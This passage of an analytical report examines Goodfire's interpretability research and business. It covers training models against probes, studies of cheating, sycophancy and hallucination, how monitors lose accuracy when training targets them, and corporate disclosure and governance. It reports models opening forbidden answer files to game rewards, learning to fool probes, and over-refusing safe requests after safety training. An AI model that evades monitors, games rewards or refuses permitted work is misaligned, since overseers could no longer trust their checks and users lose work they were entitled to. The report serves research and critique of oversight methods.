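At this word, the model would learn more about pirate talk than about arithmetic. Because the features have labels, an engineer can read the scores as a list of what the model would learn. McGrath's list also included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So," neither of which helps with arithmetic. An engineer could write "stop talking like a pirate," and software would drop the features with matching labels from the update. In a more ambitious version, a language model would review every update against a written set of principles and decide what to keep.

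Researchers can already do the reading step without Goodfire. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used an SAE to track a model during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The features that grew along with the reward responded mostly to paragraph breaks, new lines and other formatting.

Choosing among the lessons is harder. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the update, fails because the model finds another way to learn what the data rewards. He writes that "there are algorithms that allow this" but doesn't say which one would solve the pirate example. He lists four published methods that inspired Goodfire, and says the company's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. He also concedes that a developer could fix the pirate problem by writing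 the same solutions in ordinary English, but sees an advantage in intentional design because it would need no extra data.

### The objection

Even if a probe detects deception accurately before training, a model rewarded for keeping the probe's score low can learn to deceive less, or to deceive just as much in a way the probe misses. The score falls in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one happened.

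Training on interpretability signals could make more than a single probe unreliable. Some researchers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models. If developers also train on the same signals, a model may pass the check only because it has learned to produce clean results. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique." In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Benson (2026) asked whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly.

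McGrath agrees that the simplest version fails. His principle is "don't fight backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change). According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks training will get around any barrier, so a successful method has to make the desired behaviour the easiest to learn. He and Balsam acknowledged that their techniques were immature and probably shouldn't yet be used on frontier models.

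### The hallucination study

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to follow this principle with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model. In a summary with the same title, Goodfire calls the study its first concrete demonstration of intentional design. The study uses probes to supply a reward, which differs from the method in the pirate example.

The researchers asked Gemma for long factual answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, picked out the factual claims and marked the false ones. The researchers then trained probes to imitate its judgements. When the probes flag a claim, the system asks Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes then score the withdrawal or correction, and that score is the main part of the reward.

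During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own activations had no effect on the frozen copy, so the model could earn a higher reward only by writing different text.

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this describes the whole system. If the original model made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down as follows:

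100 − 10 − 35 − 13 = 42

Only 10 points of the 58% reduction in mistakes come from the trained model making fewer of them, so a customer who took only the trained weights would get a 10% reduction. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections while Gemma is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves resolve the other 13. To reach 58%, the system also generates 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose the best.

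Much of the benefit comes from monitoring. Even the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the system monitored it and inserted corrections. Training seems to have made the model more accurate without making it evasive, since it averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

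The probes also still worked after training. The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, though the researchers checked this on only one training run. On the trained model, the monitor found 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of its warnings were right. Comparing these figures with the earlier validation doesn't show how much training reduced the monitor's accuracy, because in that validation Gemini had already located the claims for the probe.

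Gemini labelled the data for the probes and also graded the final results, so any consistent error it made would affect both. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

### Cheating, sycophancy and chest X-rays

In November 2026, Goodfire published a broader study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, in which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained several models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Booth reports that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

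Fel and colleagues distinguish between two instructions a developer might give: not to express a concept, for example by writing harmful answers, and not to rely on it. A model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, but it shouldn't use it to make its decision.

In the cheating experiment, a model with 9 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles. The answer was in a file, and the researchers told the model not to open it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then used a probe for cheating to change the reward. At full strength, the formula was:

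new reward = old reward − 0.4s

Here s is how far an attempt's probe score lies above the average for its group of 32 attempts, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a cheating attempt and an honest one both earn a reward of 1, but the cheating attempt's probe score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the honest one's is 0.5 below. The cheating attempt now earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the honest one earns 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

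Cheating almost disappeared, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random pattern had no such effect, so the effect depended on what the probe measured. Discarding the attempts that cheated prevented cheating in only one of three training runs. The effect of the probe carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on. The model with ordinary training opened a forbidden answer file in 99% of these puzzles, compared with at most 0.4% for the models trained with a probe.

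But the arithmetic puzzles made honesty unusually easy. Each puzzle gave a range, and the answer was always the lowest number in it. A model that noticed this could earn the full reward without cheating. On real tasks the honest solution may be much harder to find, so a model has more to gain by cheating.

In the sycophancy experiment, researchers asked OLMo 3, an open language model, factual questions, objected to its answers, and counted how often it changed them. It gave in more often after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, although fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic. The simpler method of removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on its sycophancy pattern kept sycophancy near its level before preference training, and the model still improved on standard benchmarks. The method also worked on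 models with 13 billion and 32 billion weights.

The chest X-ray experiment comes closest to the plan in McGrath's essay. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers chose 1,152 training X-rays so that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. A language model then flagged which of 120 SAE features were not evidence of disease, including drains, electrode leads and text at the edge of the image.

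Ordinary training was 33.3% accurate on the worst group of patients, while training on balanced data was 56.0% accurate. Penalising reliance on the features the language model chose matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Around 56% is also far too low for hospital use, although the results show that labelled features can replace some of the missing data.

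### The probes after training

Fel and colleagues also measured whether the probes still worked after training, which depended mainly on how training used them. A developer can adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score on the model's activations. The developer can also use the probe to score finished attempts and train the model to make the better ones more likely, as in the hallucination study. The table gives balanced accuracy for cheating, where guessing scores 0.5, and AUROC for the other two.

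| Behaviour | Use of the probe in training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Direct | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating | Scoring attempts | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Sycophancy | Penalty on reliance | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Harmful answers | Direct | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers | Scoring attempts | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |

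The X-ray experiment can't answer the question, because the researchers froze the part of the model that produced the activations.

Direct training made the original probe for harmful answers less reliable, as critics had feared. In one longer run, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, which means that it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The information was still in the model, and a new probe could read it. A developer that expects this problem and has labelled examples can therefore fit another probe, but one that kept using the old probe would see reassuring scores from a monitor that no longer worked.

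Keeping the probe accurate does not guarantee good behaviour. Training with a reward from a frozen copy reduced the measured harmfulness of two models from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14–20% of safe requests, up from 2%. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

Results from outside Goodfire are less favourable. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalising or filtering out the cheating a monitor detected left high rates of undetected cheating. Gradient routing, one of the methods that inspired McGrath, lets the model learn to cheat in a detachable part of the network, which the developer then removes. After removal, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero.

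*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a reward for a robot built from SAE features associated with success. Choosing actions that scored much higher on this reward did not make the robot succeed more often. Two student projects at Stanford had similar problems. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a probe that identified correct arithmetic almost perfectly, but adding it to the reward made the model's performance collapse. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro found that training lowered a sycophancy probe's score without significantly changing how sycophantic another model judged the answers.

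These outside studies are mostly small, and their training methods differ from Goodfire's, so they don't contradict its results, but they show that an accurate probe can still make a bad reward. Both favourable studies come from a company that hopes to profit from the technique, and Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results will hold at frontier scale.

### Separate methods for training and checking

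As a remedy, McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability methods and checking the finished model with another. A method used in training has to run constantly, so it must use little compute, while a final check can be slow and thorough. He suggests training with tools such as SAEs and saving others for the final check, including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that can investigate for a long time.

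Some evidence suggests that a probe can remain useful after training that doesn't use it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to detect whether a problem gave enough information to derive its answer, then trained the model without using the probe. In the runs where training made the model bluff, the probe could still rank the two kinds of problem, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99. But in the ten runs that started from the simpler of two tasks, the average score for problems without a derivable answer had moved to the wrong side of the original threshold. A monitor can therefore still rank cases well but give wrong alarms until someone resets its threshold.

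The remedy works best if the two sets of methods fail in different ways. If each misses 10% of problems, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same problems. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and that a common principle such as superposition, the theory Cammarata later disputed, would limit how different the tools can be. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns.

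The November study doesn't test this remedy. When an old probe failed, Fel and colleagues usually recovered the information by training another probe of the same type, but this required labelled examples, which nobody has for an unforeseen problem.

Even a truly different check can wear out with repeated use. Suppose that a developer retrains its model whenever the final check finds a problem. Each attempt has a 20% chance of fixing the problem, a 5% chance of hiding it from the check, and a 75% chance of failing again. The developer stops when the model passes:

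0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

One in five of the models that pass would still have the problem, even though no one trained directly on the check. The figures are invented, but the effect can occur without anyone intending it. Fel and colleagues point out that developers already create this kind of pressure when they adjust rewards after noticing bad behaviour.

A separate check must also be kept out of training, but Goodfire publishes much of its research, and any developer can use a published method in training. McGrath calls all the possible solutions hypothetical and has said he would support using these techniques in a frontier training run only if this problem had a strong solution.

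### Byrnes's defence and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Benson's question by arguing that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability signals to rewards, though he offered no opinion on Goodfire. His example was human compassion. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away. The brain is apparently rewarding a belief, which is something like rewarding a model through a probe, yet compassion doesn't usually wear off with age.

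Byrnes also thinks that some ways of making the connection would make AI more dangerous, and that researchers need a theory to tell the good ways from the bad. He expected that theory to be quite different from Goodfire's work. His defence depends on keeping the part of a system that forms beliefs separate from the part that learns what to value, so that the reward can't directly reshape the beliefs it is based on. Another commenter thought this would be hard with language models. Goodfire's frozen copy provides some of this separation, but the model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misjudges.

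One participant in the discussion suggested that splitting an update into labelled features might avoid the usual problem. A critic replied that this would help only if engineers knew every feature and interpreted it correctly; otherwise, training would push the unwanted behaviour into the parts they didn't understand. Another critic compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, because the essay put no limit on how hard training could push against the measure.

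Requiring complete knowledge is too strict for many products. A hospital would benefit from a classifier that ignored chest drains even if it still used another shortcut. The requirement is more reasonable for a powerful model that might deceive its developer, because the greatest danger may be a form of deception that nobody has labelled.

### An easier product to sell

Better training is easier to sell than assurance because a client can measure the result. The client can count hallucinations before and after training, and compare the savings with the price. A client that pays for an inspection that finds no problems can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the inspection was poor.

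The hallucination study gives Goodfire a cost advantage to advertise as well. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064:

$344,064 / $3,818 ≈ 90

The comparison covers only the rewards, not the cost of having Gemini label the data for the probes. But a client could reuse the probes in later training runs. The sycophancy result may be a better selling point, because the client's engineers can't fix sycophancy by cleaning the data.

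Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the technique "could be a breakthrough." She added that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvement justified the human effort of finding and interpreting the right patterns. In the X-ray experiment, a language model did some of that work, which would reduce the human effort needed if this approach proved reliable elsewhere.

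The price a client pays for this training is unlikely to reflect all the harm done if a monitor stops working as a result. The client gets a better model immediately, while much of the harm may fall on the model's users or on outside inspectors who rely on similar methods. This negative spillover gives both the client and the interpretability company a reason to take more risk than the public would want, even if both are careful about their own interests.

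People who follow Goodfire disagree about how much it depends on this business. After Goodfire announced its February 2026 funding round, one critic described the company's whole value as using interpretability to measure misalignment and then training against that measurement. Another commenter thought that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath confirmed this. He also thought it highly unlikely that the leading AI developers would be among its main customers. The critic remained doubtful, citing Goodfire's marketing and unnamed people who had worked with the company or knew it well.

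Goodfire's public statements partly support the critic. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a February 2026 interview with Goodfire's staff, describes the company's "core bet" as a response to a broken way of building AI, in which data is developers' only reliable means of control. Silico is a tool for training models as well as debugging them.

The published work fits McGrath's account better. Of the eight items Goodfire listed between 29 April and 14 May 2026, only one mentions training in its title. Two weeks of titles is a small sample, but the best-documented client projects, with Rakuten, Prima Mente and Mayo Clinic, are also not about training. Intentional design is central to Goodfire's plans, but little public evidence suggests that it was central to the company's early sales.

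## What the companies disclose, and what binds them to a public purpose

Most of the evidence about Goodfire comes from the company itself, which chooses what to publish about its research and clients. Goodfire has described itself as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' profit. Outsiders judging whether it serves a public purpose therefore depend on what it discloses and on what the law allows anyone to enforce.

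### Five kinds of openness

A company can publish all its papers and still disclose little about its code, failed results, clients or internal rules. Two nonprofits, Transluce and FAR.AI, make useful comparisons. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* is an appeal for donations that describes the organisation's work and spending plans. FAR.AI, which researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, gives its financial and consulting rules in *We are committed to transparency*.

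| Kind of openness | Goodfire | Transluce | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Nearly all its research, by its own account | Methods and some test reports | Findings that its contracts don't make confidential |
| Code and trained interpreters | SAEs for six models, but not Silico | Public tools and neuron descriptions | Not covered by its rules |
| Failed results | Some unfavourable comparisons, but no full record | None in its appeal | Not covered by its rules |
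| Client outcomes | Selected successes | Named users and a few results | Often confidential |
| Internal policy | A safety policy from 2024, but no accounts | Planned spending by category | Tax filings, consulting rules and a whistleblower policy |

In August 2026 Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had "published nearly all of our research." Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how much research Goodfire has done. He also said the vast majority of the company's research effort goes into breaking models down into understandable parts, and a small amount into steering training. He gave no percentages, and the remark didn't cover client work.

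Goodfire can publish its findings, which attract researchers and reassure clients, and still protect its product by keeping its procedures secret. According to Balsam, one of Silico's main advantages is the "research taste" that Goodfire's staff have written into the agent's instructions. A competitor can't get those instructions from a Goodfire paper, but anyone who had them could copy much of the product quickly. Goodfire has the same reason not to name the training algorithm behind intentional design. McGrath has said that a technique that changes a client's whole training system is hard to sell without revealing it, and that the client could then easily do without Goodfire.

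Trained interpreters, such as SAEs and similar networks that help researchers interpret a model, are more useful to outsiders than a paper alone. Goodfire offers SAEs for six models on Hugging Face, including DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* came with databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. But the newest of the six SAEs dates from August 2025. Free SAEs advertised Ember while it was on sale. Goodfire now has less to gain from releasing them, since its main product is a research agent and some of its researchers doubt the theory behind SAEs.

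The SAEs for the two Llama models are also incomplete. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% from the larger one's. The removed features included "dead" ones and harmful ones, and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. A researcher who doesn't find a harmful feature in the smaller SAE therefore can't conclude that the SAE never learned it. Goodfire's December 2024 safety policy allowed safety researchers to request access to the filtered features.

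Leaving out failed results can make a useless method look good. Suppose that each test of such a method has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success in 20 tests is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Balsam says a Silico subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, so one user could run 20 within a month. Readers who see only a successful experiment need to know how many attempts came before it.

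Goodfire discloses some failures, such as the comparison in which DeBERTa beat its SAE probe. Balsam also admitted in August that training against a probe sometimes fails, though he said that Goodfire had made it work on models with up to a trillion weights. The study Goodfire published in November only covered models with up to 32 billion weights, so readers cannot use it to examine the larger result.

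In the same interview, Balsam said that too little steering with Ember, which Goodfire no longer appeared to sell, did nothing, and too much produced gibberish. He said this happens because some concepts lie along curves, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which outside researchers published a month before Ember's launch, found that steering helped a model resist jailbreaks but made it worse at benchmark tasks unrelated to refusal.

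An in-house team can be more direct about failures when its employer doesn't sell the method. Google DeepMind lost no customers when its researchers announced that SAEs had performed worse than they had hoped. A start-up with an SAE product would have risked its sales by making the same announcement, and would have helped its competitors avoid the same mistake.

Clients and interpretability companies both have reasons to keep their work together quiet. A client doesn't want its competitors to learn about its model's faults, and the company doesn't want to advertise work that found nothing. The Cognitive Revolution names two businesses that use Silico: Baseten, which is studying how to compress the working memory a model builds up as it reads, and Prime Intellect, which is automating the later stages of training. It gives no results for either. FAR.AI says non-disclosure agreements often prevent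 it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available ones.

Goodfire's 2024 safety policy promised regular safety audits and transparent communication about safety measures. The company's blog lists 13 posts from November 2024 to February 2026, and none of the Goodfire titles suggests an audit report. Balsam said that Silico's guardrails include monitors that read activations and language models that act as judges, but he wouldn't describe all the guardrails because that would make them easier to evade. This is a good reason to keep a filter's details secret, but it doesn't apply to an audit summary or to how staff time is divided between clients and research. Transluce published a spending plan that allocates 60% to existing research, 15% to testing models and urgent risks, 10% each to governance and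 new projects, and 5% to overhead.

### Reading a company's claims

A company can mislead readers without inventing anything, because, as Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, bias enters its research through emphasis and framing. Moller notes that Anthropic's post about emotion concepts in its model Claude has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller also argues that almost every major result comes with two arguments, one about the model and another that the people who made the discovery are the right people to trust with the model. Readers can accept the first without the second. Moller gives Goodfire as an example of a firm that sells a way of seeing models instead of the models themselves. Moller also has something to sell, a new publication about who gets to explain AI, and its appeal depends partly on readers sharing this suspicion of company research.

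The choice of baseline can decide whether a product looks good. When Goodfire launched Ember, it wrote that classifiers built on its features "may offer advantages in speed and cost" over prompting and fine-tuning, and might generalise better than fine-tuned models. Goodfire chose the comparisons itself and described the testing as initial. Despite these caveats, a customer who read the announcement quickly would not have expected a fine-tuned model to match or beat Goodfire's probe, as DeBERTa later did in the Rakuten study.

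Readers can check a claim more easily if they have the data or the model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* calls the SAEs "state-of-the-art." Goodfire had relied largely on language models to judge how well steering worked, but anyone could download the SAEs and test them. The Alzheimer's finding is harder to check because an outside group would need suitable blood samples of its own.

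Lindsey and colleagues tested the prophage feature and found that an existing tool beat it, which shows why independent repetition matters. They could make this comparison because Goodfire and Arc Institute had released the SAE and the model. A company that makes such tests possible deserves more trust than one that publishes only its own scores, even when the tests go badly.

Publicity can also come before the evidence. News outlets reported Cammarata's 90% estimate before Goodfire published its more systematic study of neurons. Goodfire published McGrath's essay on intentional design on 5 February 2026, the same day it announced its funding round. In the headline of its press release, Goodfire said it had raised the money "to Design Models with Interpretability." The broader study of that kind of training came out nine months later.

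Endorsements also need checking. In its August 2024 funding announcement, Goodfire quoted Cammarata, whom it described as a leading researcher formerly at OpenAI, calling Goodfire "the best team to bridge that gap" between research and practice. By May 2025 he was a co-author on Goodfire's blog. His decision to work with the company suggests he meant what he said, but a reader in 2024 would probably have taken it as an outsider's opinion.

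### Non-disparagement terms and the denial of secret research

Former employees can correct a company's account of itself if their contracts allow it, but a non-disparagement clause prohibits them from saying anything negative about the company. Such clauses have been standard in American separation agreements for years, according to *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (Shen, 2024).

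In an online discussion of Goodfire's February 2026 funding round, a critic alleged that the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and, in some cases, secret ones. The critic offered no documents. McGrath replied that he didn't think it appropriate to go into the details, but that Goodfire no longer had such terms in its default paperwork. He accepted that this would make the critic trust the company less.

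McGrath's reply implies that the default paperwork once contained these terms. It doesn't address whether any agreements were secret or whether people who had already signed are now free to speak. Even if the terms have been removed from the default paperwork, they could still appear in individual agreements.

Secrecy makes such a clause more damaging. Suppose ten people leave a company, five with a good opinion of it and five with a bad one, and all ten have signed the clause. The public hears five favourable accounts and no unfavourable ones. If people know about the clause, they can give the praise less weight, but if it is secret, they have no reason to. Ordinary confidentiality does less harm because it prevents both praise and criticism of what it covers, such as a client's model.

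Other AI companies have faced the same complaint. An account on Willison's blog (2024) describes an OpenAI agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. Nothing on record suggests that Goodfire tied its terms to shares. An Anthropic co-founder said his company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements but was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. McGrath's reply did not include that last assurance.

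In the August 2026 interview, Balsam brought up another suspicion himself. "We are not secretly doing RSI in the back room," he said, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced the episode by saying that Balsam dispels rumours about "hidden research agendas." McGrath had made a similar commitment in February, when he wrote that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. Balsam's denial is Goodfire's own statement about itself, and former employees who were free to criticise the company would be better witnesses.

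Goodfire could abandon either commitment without anyone else's approval. A commitment written into its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company, would be harder to drop.

### Delaware's public benefit law

Ho favoured the public benefit corporation before he founded Goodfire, and the company described itself as one from 2024. An older company page included this description, but by May 2026 Goodfire's introductory page no longer did. The Cognitive Revolution still referred to Goodfire's "public benefit charter" in August, so the omission isn't good evidence that the company has changed its legal form.

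None of these descriptions names the state where Goodfire is incorporated. Delaware, the usual choice for American start-ups with venture capital, introduced the public benefit corporation on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. If Goodfire is a Delaware company, the rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* apply.

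The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. A public benefit can be any positive effect, including a scientific or technological one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. In 2024 Goodfire gave its purpose as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems." If its certificate uses similar words, publishing research would clearly serve that purpose. Goodfire could argue that a private study for a client does too, because the client's engineers then understand their model better.

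The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy their duties in balancing them if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict.

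At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses the company's success. The company must publish the statement or use an outside standard only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. At Goodfire's valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, and treating all shares as equally valuable, they would need:

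0.02 × $1,250,000,000 = $25,000,000

If each employee owned 0.1% of the company, 20 of them would have to sue together. A user harmed by a client's model could not sue under this rule, nor could a safety researcher who thought Goodfire had abandoned its mission. The people with enough shares are mostly founders and investors, who have the least financial reason to object if the company puts profit ahead of its public purpose.

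Suppose Goodfire's board wants to move every researcher to client work. The directors study the company's finances, hear the chief scientist's objections and vote for the change. They record that the revenue will keep the company in business and that safer client models will benefit the public. Stockholders with 2% of the shares could sue, but they would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, and many sensible people would. In its next statement to stockholders, the board could replace its research objectives with targets for client work and report that it had met them.

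The same rules would protect a board that made the opposite choice. If Goodfire kept half its researchers on open-ended work and an investor complained about the lost income, the directors could answer that the law required them to weigh the public benefit. The legal form therefore gives managers who want to do research a defence against impatient investors, but it does little to make other managers support research.

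A company could bind itself more tightly by requiring, in its certificate, a public statement every year and certification by an outside body. The certificate could also provide that failing to balance the interests counts as bad faith or disloyalty, which the law otherwise rules out when the directors have no conflict of interest. But the public benefit rules require no special vote to remove these provisions, so stockholders can later vote to drop them under the ordinary procedure for amending a certificate.

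### Nonprofits, in-house teams and grants

Other ways of organising interpretability research replace investors with donors, an employer or a grant-maker.

| Form | Main source of money | Access to models | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation, such as Goodfire | Investors and clients | Open models, and clients' models by contract | The company, within its contracts |
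| Nonprofit, such as Transluce or FAR.AI | Donations, with some paid work | Open models, and closed ones by agreement | The nonprofit, within its contracts |
| In-house team, such as Google DeepMind's | The employer | The employer's closed models | The employer |
| Grant-funded research, often at universities | Grants for particular projects | Mostly open models | Usually the researchers |

Being a nonprofit doesn't remove commercial pressure. When Transluce wrote its appeal, it was earning about 20% of its funding and hoped to turn that income into a sustainable business. It wanted donations partly so that it could put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used its software for analysing AI agents, and an independent evaluator might have to criticise those two companies' models. Transluce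 has been committed to open tools since its launch, when it argued that deciding whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation."

FAR.AI limits this pressure with a number. For-profit AI developers may provide no more than 10% of its annual revenue, so a single $1 million engagement would require a total of at least:

$1,000,000 / 0.10 = $10,000,000

Goodfire couldn't survive on sales if it adopted a similar limit on all its clients. FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish findings that aren't confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition.

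Donors can have their own interests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its rating methods, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The commentator concedes that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply favorable, but objects to the arrangement regardless of the ratings.

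Donations also limit an organisation's size. Transluce hoped to raise $11 million in a year, while Goodfire raised $150 million in one round, nearly 14 times as much. This supports Ho's argument that venture capital lets an organisation grow faster. But Goodfire also has to pay for sales, product development and client work, so the public may not get 14 times as much research.

In-house researchers have the best access to closed models. Moller cites a report which found that researchers without access to a model's internals abandon the questions that require it. The deepest studies of closed models therefore tend to come from people whose employer wants the public to trust those models. Google DeepMind's unfavourable SAE results show that an in-house team can publish bad news, but those results concerned a research method, and a serious fault in a product on sale would be harder to disclose.

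Grant-funded researchers have no customers to please, but a grant covers a particular project and then runs out. Leap Labs later moved away from the work its grant had supported. Grants also rarely pay for access to closed models or for the computing power to study the largest open ones.

Goodfire plans to grant researchers access to Silico, and Balsam says the grants will also cover the life sciences. They could fill part of that gap by letting safety researchers study models that would otherwise be too expensive. But a researcher who needs Goodfire to renew that access has a reason not to criticise the company, even without a non-disparagement clause.

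## AI developers as customers, shareholders and subjects of inspection

Goodfire similarly depends on the leading AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind own many of the models that people most want explained, and they control white-box access to them. They also employ researchers who could do Goodfire's work. A developer can therefore be at the same time Goodfire's customer, its competitor and its only source of white-box access to a model.

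In September 2026, Ai2, the nonprofit that makes OLMo, described how Goodfire predicted changes in an open model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had released the model and the materials for the relevant stage of training. To repeat the work on a closed model, Goodfire would need the developer to agree to share both.

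### Why developers might be poor customers

In the February 2026 online discussion of Goodfire's funding round, McGrath gave several commercial reasons for not expecting much business from the leading developers. He said any of them would want exclusive use of a technique, so Goodfire would in effect have a single buyer and would need an enormous deal. A deal that size would give the buyer a strong incentive to do without Goodfire, and the work is very close to what the buyer's own staff do best. The best techniques would also probably require major changes to the buyer's training system, so Goodfire would have to reveal its methods to sell them.

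Suppose that three developers would each pay Goodfire $30 million a year. One that wanted exclusivity would have to pay at least:

3 × $30,000,000 = $90,000,000

For the same money, it could employ 90 researchers at $1 million each and own everything they discovered. The figures are invented, but they show why a high price alone doesn't solve the problem.

The critic asked why Goodfire didn't promise never to sell to these companies. McGrath replied that it might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he thought were almost certainly harmless, or modest improvements such as fewer hallucinations. He said that if Goodfire ever found a training technique that met a high standard of safety, it would also want developers to use it, because the technique would be useless unless someone applied it when it mattered. He admitted he had not yet worked out how that would happen.

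The critic expected a developer to start as a user or partner and eventually buy Goodfire, which would avoid most of the problems on McGrath's list. A buyer would get exclusivity, the methods and the people who understand them all at once. The critic also doubted that the techniques required major changes, since a developer could add rewards based on interpretability signals late in training. If Goodfire didn't serve frontier developers, the critic couldn't see how its investors would make money.

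Later events partly supported each of them. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, as The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported, but the two companies did not agree on a sale. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. McGrath's doubts in February were mainly about training techniques, and OpenAI's security incidents over the summer may have increased demand for other services.

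Open-ended research seems to have helped attract OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

A closer relationship with OpenAI also makes it harder for Goodfire to keep McGrath's promise not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic asked how Goodfire could keep that promise while serving developers who had made such a system their goal for the next two or three years. McGrath answered that these developers were unlikely to be among its main customers, but that answer is weaker if Goodfire now plans to sell to several of them.

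### OpenAI's embedded assessments

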